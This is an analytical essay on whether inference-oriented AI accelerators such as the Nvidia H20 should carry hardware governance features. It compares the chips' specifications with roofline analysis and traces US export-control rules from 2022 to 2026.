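# Should inference-oriented AI chips such as the Nvidia H20 carry governance features?

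## The H20 and the argument for covering it

The Nvidia H20 is a data-centre processor for artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia designed it for customers in China, with performance just below the 2023 US limits on chip exports. It has little computing power for a chip of its kind but very fast memory, which suits it to generating text with a trained AI model rather than to training a new one. Chips with this balance are called inference-oriented accelerators.

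US policymakers have argued about whether Nvidia should sell inference-oriented chips such as the H20 to China. A separate question is whether the chips should carry governance features, which are mechanisms in hardware, firmware or software that let an outside party verify or limit where a chip is, who uses it or what it runs. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced, concerns one such feature, location verification. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argued that the United States could use location verification to confirm that chips shipped to Abu Dhabi or Singapore had not gone on to Shenzhen. Any such requirement has to define which chips it covers. A definition based only on computing power can exclude the H20, so lawmakers have to decide whether it is worth writing one that includes it.

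### The chip

The H20 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system for training AI models, lists its main specifications. The H20 has 96 gigabytes (GB) of HBM3, a version of high-bandwidth memory. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, is 4.0 terabytes (TB) per second. It exchanges data with neighbouring chips over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, at 900 GB per second, counting both directions. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 148 teraflops, or 148 trillion operations per second.

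The H20 is naturally compared with the H100, the standard Hopper chip, which Nvidia may not freely sell to China. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 as having 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB per second of memory bandwidth and a 16-bit computing speed of about 990 teraflops. The H20 therefore has about 15% of the H100's computing speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth.

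The H20 and H100 use the same silicon. Nvidia never published the H20's number of active computing blocks, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* cites a benchmark entry that showed 78 of the 144 in the full design. That is 41% fewer than on the top H100. The H20's listed speed is 85% lower, so Nvidia must also have slowed down the remaining blocks.

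The H20 sold well. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. The Institute for Progress, in *The H20 Problem*, put 2024 production at a million chips or more, and estimated that $16 billion of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent came to another 1.3 million.

The H20's commercial position has since weakened. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Until then, the H20 had been the upper limit of what Chinese firms could legally buy, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Chinese regulators had by then banned imports of the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H20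 is therefore most useful as an example of a class of chips. The H200 has so much computing power that almost any cutoff would cover it, but a cutoff has to be written with chips like the H20 in mind to cover them.

### Training, inference and the work in between

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. Training adjusts these weights. Its longest stage has traditionally been pre-training, in which developers link thousands of chips together and the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Inference uses existing weights to make predictions.

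Inference has two stages that strain a chip differently. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel. Each weight it fetches from memory is used for many tokens at once, so calculation speed is usually the limit. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. It reads the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with each, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The H20 is slow at prefill for its class and fast at decode.

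Reinforcement learning makes it harder to sort chips into those that train models and those that only run them, because it uses inference within training. It is a form of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training, and Gao and colleagues describe it as a loop of three steps. First, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a piece of software. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating it is inference. Next, a program or another model scores the attempt. Finally, a training step uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, and the loop starts again. In the system that Gao and colleagues built, H20s handle the rollouts that involve mostly decode, while the H800, a close relative of the H100, handles the rollouts heavy in prefill and the weight updates.

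Using more computing per task during inference, known as inference scaling, can also improve the performance of a model whose weights no longer change. A developer or user can let the model reason at length, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

### How US rules measure a chip

The rules that the H20 was built around use two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Their definitions stand in ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the US export control list, whose text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. TPP is

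$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which the industry counts as two operations; hence the 2. The teraflops on a datasheet already include this doubling, so for the H20 the sum is simply

$$148 \times 16 = 2{,}368.$$

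At 8 bits the H20 runs twice as fast, at 296 teraflops, and 296 × 8 gives the same result, 2,368. Where bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's classification just by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which is the area in square millimetres of all the chip's logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* gives 814 square millimetres for the die that the H100 and H20 share, and so

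$$2{,}368 \div 814 \approx 2.9.$$

The blocks that Nvidia switched off still take up silicon and count towards the chip's area, which keeps the density low. The H20 is slightly below two cutoffs in the same entry, 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Speed at 16 bits | 148 teraflops | about 990 teraflops | about 990 teraflops |
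| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,840 | about 15,840 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | about 19.5 | about 19.5 |

Neither formula has a term for memory. An H20 with a tenth of its memory bandwidth would be far worse at decode but have exactly the same TPP and density. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the published controls for leaving out memory size and bandwidth, which both matter a great deal for AI. It finds that the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. That ratio is correct for arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to how fast either chip generates text.

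### Governance features

Proposals for governance features range from a software update to a redesigned chip. The main kinds are these:

- Location verification lets an outside party check roughly where a chip is, for instance which country it is in.
- Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that shows which chip this is and what software it has loaded.
- Workload reporting gives an outside party a reliable account of what a chip has been doing, such as how much computing went into a training run.
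- Renewable licensing makes a chip refuse to work unless it holds a valid authorisation, which the issuer can decline to renew.
- Networking limits cap how many chips an owner can join into one cluster.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms and grades them by how close they are to use. Some need no change to the chip. Cloud companies, for example, already keep billing records that show who used how many chips for how long. Others, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations on the chip, still need years of research. A requirement to "carry governance features" could therefore mean almost nothing or a great deal, depending on which mechanisms the law names.

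In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that these mechanisms should target frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capabilities. Only a handful of developers build such systems, and they are easier to oversee than the many start-ups and academic groups that also use AI hardware. If they are right, whether a chip should be covered depends on what it contributes to frontier AI.

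### Three senses of "frontier-relevant"

A chip is frontier-relevant if it can supply a substantial part of the computing used to produce or run the most capable AI models. People who disagree about the H20 are often thinking of different parts of that definition.

One sense is that the chip can pre-train a frontier model. The H20 is a possible but poor choice for this. O'Gara and colleagues say a typical frontier training cluster has more than 100,000 H100s. To match the peak 16-bit speed of that many H100s, a developer would need about 670,000 H20s. These would cost about $8 billion at the $12,000 per chip that the Institute for Progress assumes, while the H100s would cost $2.5 to $3 billion at the prices in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The developer would also have to house and connect nearly seven times as many chips.

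A Chinese company may have tried pre-training on H20s at a smaller scale. The Institute for Progress thinks Tencent probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them, because Tencent's published code mentions them. But the institute concedes that the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job. Even if Tencent used H20s for the whole run, it took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting a model under a 2023 US executive order, since revoked.

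A chip can also be frontier-relevant because it supplies much of the computing for a model's post-training. This matters only if reinforcement learning takes a large share of the computing behind frontier models and rollouts take a large share of reinforcement learning. The H20 is also less suited to rollouts of long tasks with many turns, because these require the model to reprocess a growing history, and the chip is weak at this kind of work, called prefill.

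In the remaining sense, a chip is frontier-relevant if it can run a frontier model at a scale that gives frontier results, which takes more than serving ordinary chat requests. The idea is that with inference scaling, output quality depends on how much computing the operator can use for each task, so a country or company short of inference chips would get less out of the same weights. Such a chip could be useless for pre-training and still benefit a developer who obtained the weights elsewhere.

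### The argument

The argument for extending a requirement to chips like the H20 has four premises:

1. Inference-oriented accelerators matter to frontier AI.
2. Governance features on them would achieve something.
3. Lawmakers can write a cutoff that catches them.
4. The gain would exceed the cost.

The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* makes the fullest version of this argument. It argues that inference is now central to building frontier models as well as running them, so BIS should control inference chips, possibly by adding memory bandwidth to its measures. It also recommends that BIS track chips after export by rewarding manufacturers who build in location checks. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* and AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* also stress the shift towards inference. All three mainly argue against selling the chip, and their evidence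 is much more relevant to whether the H20 matters than to whether a feature inside it would help.

Even on the narrower point, some of the evidence is thin. The institute's most striking figure, that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published it in November 2023, before the chip went into mass production. The figure is also very close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35, or 1.19), about what one would expect for pure decode. A workload with a lot of prefill would favour the H100.

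A feature's usefulness depends on what the overseer wants to find out. Location verification can expose smuggling, but Nvidia sold the H20 to China openly, so finding one there would reveal little. US rules did forbid using H20s in a Chinese "supercomputer", which by the institute's calculation means a cluster of about 2,700 or more in one place. A country-level location check could not detect that. Workload reports or networking limits might, but they are harder to build.

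The institute suggests setting the cutoff either by memory bandwidth or by whether a data-centre chip is packaged with high-bandwidth memory that the United States already restricts as a separate part. Either cutoff would cover the H20. It is harder to exclude chips unrelated to frontier AI and to keep the cutoff sensible as memory gets faster.

The drawbacks depend heavily on the feature. O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering, the privacy of chip owners, operating costs and long lead times among the unsolved problems. Buyers may also prefer a chip without the feature. A software location check, which the Institute for Progress says needs no additional hardware, could be worth having even if the H20 contributes only modestly to frontier AI, but a licence that can shut a chip down would need a much stronger justification.

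## What makes a chip inference-oriented

The H20 has much less computing speed than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, so neither chip is faster at every task. Which one is faster depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it needs for each byte the chip moves to or from memory.

The roofline model turns arithmetic intensity into a speed limit. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, a paper on adapting language models to different chips, use it in this form:

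$$\text{speed} \le \min(\text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth},\ \text{peak computing speed})$$

A chip cannot calculate faster than its data arrives, and it cannot exceed its peak speed however much data it has. On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line as arithmetic intensity grows and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is the ridge point:

$$\text{ridge point} = \text{peak computing speed} \div \text{memory bandwidth}$$

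A task whose intensity is below the ridge point is memory-bound, because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. A task above the ridge point is compute-bound, so faster memory would not speed it up.

The table compares ridge points for 16-bit arithmetic. The figures for the A800, an older Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and for Huawei's Ascend 910B come from *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), in which the Chinese developer StepFun describes designing a model for low-cost decoding. The figures for the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100, come from *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). The H20-3e is a later H20 with more and faster memory.

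| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 990 | 3.35 | about 295 |
| H100 NVL | 835 | 3.9 | 214 |
| H200 | about 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| Ascend 910B | 280 | 1.6 | 175 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| H20-3e | 148 | 4.8 | 31 |

An inference-oriented accelerator is a chip with a low ridge point, the ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth. There is no natural cutoff for "low", but the H20 clearly qualifies because its ridge point is a quarter of the next lowest, excluding its own variant. A chip's ridge point also has to be judged against those of other chips from the same period. According to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025), computing speed has roughly tripled every two years while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6, so the ridge point of a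 typical chip nearly doubles in that time.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on both chips

Suppose an operator runs a 70-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 70 GB. Each new token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. Both chips calculate twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their ridge points at 8 bits are 74 and about 591. For now, this example ignores the attention cache, the stored data on earlier tokens that the model uses to generate new ones.

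With a single stream (one answer in progress), the chip has to read all 70 GB for each token. The H20 can do this 57 times a second (4.0 TB/s ÷ 70 GB) and the H100 48 times, so they can generate at most 57 and 48 tokens per second. At that rate, the H20 uses less than 3% of its computing speed.

Operators therefore process many streams in a batch, so that each reading of the weights produces one token for every stream. With *n* streams, the chip performs 2*n* operations per byte. The H20 reaches its ridge point of 74 operations per byte at 37 streams, when it produces about 2,100 tokens per second in total. Adding more streams only divides that output among more users. On the H100, total output keeps rising until there are about 295 streams.

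| Streams | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20 is thus up to 19% faster than the H100 below about 44 streams, and the H100 can be nearly seven times faster above that. StepFun estimates that an H20 rents for $0.80 an hour and an H800, which has the same computing speed and memory bandwidth as an H100, for $2. At those prices, the H20 delivers more performance per dollar up to about 110 streams.

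These figures cover decode only. To process a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the H20 needs at least 1.9 seconds and the H100 at least 0.3. At a batch size of one, the H20 would make up the difference only after generating about 485 tokens, because it saves just 3.4 milliseconds per token. The H100 is therefore faster when the document is long and the answer is short, even at a batch size of one.

Real systems also fall well short of the roofline when batches are small. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 with one stream and found that it used 27% of the chip's peak bandwidth, partly because the host processor was slow to issue instructions. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, measured 32% when several H100s shared the work. If an H20 loses time in the same way, its extra bandwidth gives it less than the 19% advantage that the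 specifications suggest.

### Is the H20 really faster at inference?

ChinaTalk gives a fuller version of the 20% figure from SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). It reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak and takes 25% less time between tokens at low batch sizes. ChinaTalk did not describe the test conditions, and the roofline model accounts for only part of these results. The H20's faster memory alone would cut the time between tokens by 16%. If "peak" means the highest total output at any batch size, the H100 should be far ahead on a dense model, provided it has enough memory to serve enough streams at once.

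BestHub, a technology website, reported a more modest result from a small test with stated conditions. The test compared single chips running Llama 2 13B, a dense model, at 16 bits with 16 streams. Averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100. It generated tokens faster but took longer to produce the first one. At 16 bits, a batch of 16 requires 16 operations per byte, which is below both chips' ridge points, so the roofline model predicts that the H20 will decode 19% faster. Its slower prefill would reduce that lead.

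For large services, however, the H100 is much faster than the H20 in published tests. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on H20s. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a server with eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens or generated 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second for eight H100s running a DeepSeek model. The H100 server was 3.2 times as fast at prefill and 3.9 times as fast at decode, but its prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, which made its work easier.

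StepFun's paper, which allows a closer comparison, reports 2,324 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, with 4,000 tokens of context and at most 50 milliseconds per output token. The chips were Hoppers, and the figure is too high for an H20, so they must have been H800s or something similar. Under the same time limit and with prompts of about the same length, Zhang and colleagues got 675 tokens per second from each H20, less than a third as much, even though they used a technique that guesses an extra token at each step, which StepFun's figure excludes. At StepFun's rental prices, the H20 would cost nearly 40% more per token.

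Ant Group's results also show the H20 reaching the limit of its computing speed. It produced 675 tokens per second with 32 streams per chip and 714 with 48. The 50% increase in streams raised output by only 6%, although the operator had also relaxed the time limit to 70 milliseconds.

The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an H20 contributes to a large service running a model like DeepSeek's.

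### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

The attention cache complicates the simple example because each stream needs its own, and the chip reads all of it for every new token. The arithmetic intensity of attention depends on the model's design and, as StepFun points out, does not change with the number of streams or the length of their contexts. As the context grows, attention takes up more of the work, and its intensity increasingly determines which chip is faster.

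The H20 usually has the advantage when memory, rather than computing power, limits inference. In Qwen3 32B, a dense model from Alibaba, one stream with a context of 32,000 tokens has a cache of about 4.3 GB at 8 bits, by StepFun's figures. The weights occupy about 32 GB more. A single H100 has room for 11 such streams and an H20 for 14, and neither comes close to its computing limit. The roofline estimate is about 610 tokens per second for the H20 and 465 for the H100. The H20 leads by about 30% because its memory is both larger and faster.

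DeepSeek's models reverse this. They use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the cache and needs much more arithmetic per byte. StepFun puts its intensity at 512 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache, against 32 for the larger mixture-of-experts model in the Qwen3 family. The H20's ridge point is 74, so MLA is compute-bound on it at any context length. ChinaTalk argues that very long contexts remain memory-bound even with MLA, which would let weaker chips keep up. That is true of the H100, with its ridge point of 591, but false for the H20. StepFun's theoretical costs for attention at 32,000 tokens of context show how far the two designs diverge:

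| Model | H20, per million tokens | H800, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.46 | $0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.19 | $0.53 |

Measurements confirm that the attention design can change which chip is faster. Meng and Pan modified MLA so that the same weights can run in two mathematically equivalent ways, with either a compact cache and a lot of arithmetic or a larger cache and little arithmetic. They timed only the attention step, with 128 streams and contexts of 8,192 tokens. An H800 was 5.5 times as fast as an H20-3e with the compact cache, but the H20-3e was 1.35 times as fast as the H800 with the larger one. When each chip used its better method, the H800 was still 2.6 times as fast. But when Meng and Pan simulated splitting the work over eight chips, the larger cache became the better method on both types of chip, and the H20-3e was a third faster than the H800.

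Mixture-of-experts models move the crossover in the H20's favour. Such a model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256, plus one that is always active, or about 3.5%. The tokens in a large batch together still need nearly all the experts, so the chip reads almost all the weights but does only 3.5% of the arithmetic that a dense model would require. By StepFun's formula, the batch must be 28 times larger to make up for this. For the expert layers, the H20 then reaches its computing limit at about 1,050 streams instead of 37, and the H100 overtakes it at about 1,250 instead of 44.

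Large operators can gather that many streams by spreading the experts over many chips. DeepSeek's setup uses 320 chips for decode, according to StepFun. The network between servers then becomes a constraint. StepFun calculates that an H800 can use its full computing speed only if at least 5.8% of the experts are active, because a sparser model needs such large batches that the network cannot carry the data in time. For the H20, the minimum is only 0.7%. StepFun assumed eight network cards per H20 server, while Ant Group's servers had four, but even double that minimum, 1.4%, would be well below the 3.5% of experts that are active in DeepSeek's model.

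In Ant Group's tests, 16 chips pooled their streams. With 32 streams per chip and two tokens per stream, each step sent about 1,000 tokens through the experts. At roughly that number, this part of the work should become compute-bound on the H20. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) had already made attention compute-bound.

A mixture-of-experts model can gain little from more memory bandwidth. The H200 has the H100's computing speed with 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory, so comparing the two isolates the effect of memory. On the dense Llama 3.3 70B, SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* found that the H200 processed 79% more tokens per second when each user received 38 tokens per second, and 115% more when each received 58. On gpt-oss 120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, SemiAnalysis measured gains of only 7% to 11%.

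### Inference chips with other balances

Some chips designed for inference have the opposite balance to the H20. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill. The technical notes in *Rubin CPX* give its planned speed as 30 petaflops at 4 bits, but assume that this figure counts a shortcut for skipping zeros, without which the speed would be about half. The chip was to have 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory found in graphics cards, which is slower and cheaper than high-bandwidth memory, because prefill depends on computing speed. Even at that lower speed, and with memory as fast as the H20's, it would have had a ridge point of about 3,750 operations per byte. Rubin CPX would therefore not count as an inference-oriented accelerator, even though it was designed solely for inference.

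It is unclear whether Nvidia will ever sell the Rubin CPX. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from Nvidia's plans in March. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reported that, around the start of September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Nvidia had revived it with 168 GB of high-bandwidth memory and nearly the computing speed of a standard Rubin chip. In November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed it cancelled the chip it had announced earlier. Both reports could be right if Nvidia dropped only the original design. Kuo's version would work alongside an equal number of standard Rubin chips, and the CPX chips would process prompts while the standard chips generate answers.

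Nvidia does sell a separate line for decode. The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia said in August 2026 was in full production, keeps the model's data in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that ordinary GPUs suit training and prefill, while chips like the LPU suit decode, where power used for bandwidth yields more tokens than power used for arithmetic. The drawback is that each LPU has only 500 MB of SRAM, so a rack of 256 holds 128 GB, according to Nvidia's figures. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example fits on one H20 but would fill more than half a rack of LPUs.

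Nvidia built the LPU to generate tokens alongside other processors that do the rest of the work, so "inference chip" describes it fairly well. The term fits the H20 less well. The H20 is an ordinary Hopper GPU with most of its computing speed removed, and it is "inference-oriented" only in that its memory bandwidth is high relative to its remaining computing speed. It can run the same training software as an H100.

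Training processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so it is mostly compute-bound, and the H20's fast memory helps little. The chip's low ridge point does mean its arithmetic units rarely wait for data. Within a server, H20s can exchange data more than twice as fast as H800s, although Zhang and colleagues list only half the H800's network capacity between servers.

The main drawback of training on H20s rather than H100s is that it takes longer. According to ChinaTalk, training typically uses 30% to 50% of a chip's peak computing speed. At 40%, 10,000 H20s would take about 68 days to complete a training run the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large (3.5 × 10²⁴ operations), while 10,000 H100s would take about 10 days.

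## How the H20 fell below the cutoffs and was later restricted

The H20's unusual balance comes from US export rules. BIS has changed what it measures several times since 2022, and Nvidia has usually responded with new chips for China.

### October 2022: computing power and interconnect bandwidth

Under the rule of 7 October 2022, an AI chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once. Its computing power had to be at least 4,800, in a unit that BIS later replaced with TPP. Its interconnect bandwidth also had to be at least 600 GB per second, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to the chip's own memory. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, met both conditions, with 600 GB per second and

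$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992.$$

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by reducing the interconnect speed. The A800 and H800 kept the computing speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 GB per second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the original speed as 600 GB per second, which is correct for the A100, but the H100's was 900. With a TPP of about 15,840, the H800 had more than three times the computing power specified in the rule, yet Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to build a language model.

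Slower links hinder training because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS then dropped the interconnect condition from ECCN 3A090. In reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate measure in the entry, but the revised entry has no such measure. A transfer-rate measure remains only in 3A991.p, an entry for less sensitive chips, and it still excludes traffic to volatile memory, which includes HBM.

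TPP on its own would have left an obvious way round the rule, since a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. BIS added performance density to prevent this. For data-centre chips, the entry had two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
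| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 cutoff. The chip runs at 148 teraflops and would have reached the cutoff at 150. Its density of 2.9 is well above the 1.6 threshold that applies from a TPP of 2,400, so only the two-teraflop shortfall kept it from meeting both thresholds.

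The H20 also had to avoid the last row, which applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 9% below that threshold because its die is large. If Nvidia had built an equally fast chip on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, instead of 814, 3A090.b would have covered it.

A slightly faster H20 would have fallen under 3A090.b, but this would not have banned it from China outright, because BIS had created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for data-centre chips in this tier. An exporter to China had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies and could refuse to let the exporter use the exception. The actual H20 faced no review unless the buyer or the intended use was itself restricted.

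The new rule dropped the interconnect condition, so Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB per second. This was more than twice the bandwidth of the H800, which the new rule covered.

### Why BIS did not count memory bandwidth

BIS explained its cutoffs in terms of training. It wrote that it had to lower them to cover chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and it asked for comments on how to limit the entry to chips that raised concerns about training large systems. This focus may explain why the cutoffs left out memory bandwidth, although BIS did not give this reason. Training is mostly compute-bound, so TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for it, and memory bandwidth would add little.

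The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave some thought to inference, naming the deployment of AI models, as well as their development, among its worries about China. It also treated high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a sign of an advanced AI chip. If a Chinese-owned company ordered a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the factory was to assume that exporting it to China probably required a licence, unless it could show otherwise. In 2023, BIS used this memory-based marker to help factories spot suspicious orders, but not to decide which chips the entry covered.

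In the same document, BIS made an early official proposal for governance features. It invited designs that would prevent a chip from helping to train a large model, so that the chip could leave the control list. Its example was a group of up to 256 accelerators that could communicate outside the group at no more than 1 GB per second. Each device might use a cryptographic key, held in tamper-proof hardware, to prove its identity to the others.

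Such a limit would obstruct training across thousands of chips but would barely affect inference. Ant Group needed only 16 H20s to decode with DeepSeek-R1. At the highest rate per chip in its tests, 256 H20s would produce less than 1 megabyte of text per second, which is under a thousandth of the limit.

### December 2024: memory as a separate part

The Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covered memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of package area. Chinese companies need such memory for their own AI processors, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see it as a key chokepoint.

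The new control did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. This avoided regulating the same product twice, since 3A090 already had cutoffs for processors. But the H20 was below those cutoffs, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to import HBM3 separately could still import 96 GB of it on every H20 without one.

### April 2025: a licence requirement by letter

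On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. BIS can impose a requirement like this by writing to individual companies, without changing the control list.

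Press reports gave three cutoffs, any one of which was enough:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB per second
- a combined total of 1,700 GB per second

These figures do not fit Nvidia's description very well, because 1,400 is only 35% of the H20's memory bandwidth, so a chip could have far less bandwidth than the H20 and still need a licence. But Nvidia's next products suggest that the reported figures were correct. Nvidia planned a chip called the B30 with GDDR7 in place of HBM3, and press reports put the memory bandwidth of a related chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, at 1,398 GB per second. Nvidia probably chose that number to stay just under a cutoff of 1,400.

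According to the reported figures, the H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth. That bandwidth is nearly three times the memory cutoff, which also puts the chip far above the cutoff for memory and interconnect bandwidth combined. Its NVLink connection and its link to the host computer together carry about 1,030 GB per second, just below the interconnect cutoff. The letter restricted chips based on their bandwidth, regardless of their TPP.

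The government justified this criterion by telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, not by pointing to inference. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Nvidia lists the H20 at 74 teraflops in its 32-bit format for matrix calculations, so the Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 chips would reach the 32-bit threshold. BIS already required a licence to export H20s for such a system, but only if the exporter knew or had reason to know of that intended use. After the letter, Nvidia needed a licence whatever the customer intended.

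Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. It recorded a smaller charge, $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials.

### The reversal and the government's share

The halt to sales lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

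The Congressional Research Service raises two legal problems with this arrangement. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a 2018 statute bars BIS from charging a fee for considering or issuing an export licence. Some former officials also objected that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue.

After the reversal, Nvidia still had to apply for licences, but the government was now willing to grant them. In December 2025 President Trump extended this approach to the much more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share.

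### January 2026: a bandwidth limit with a different purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into regulations on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason not to.

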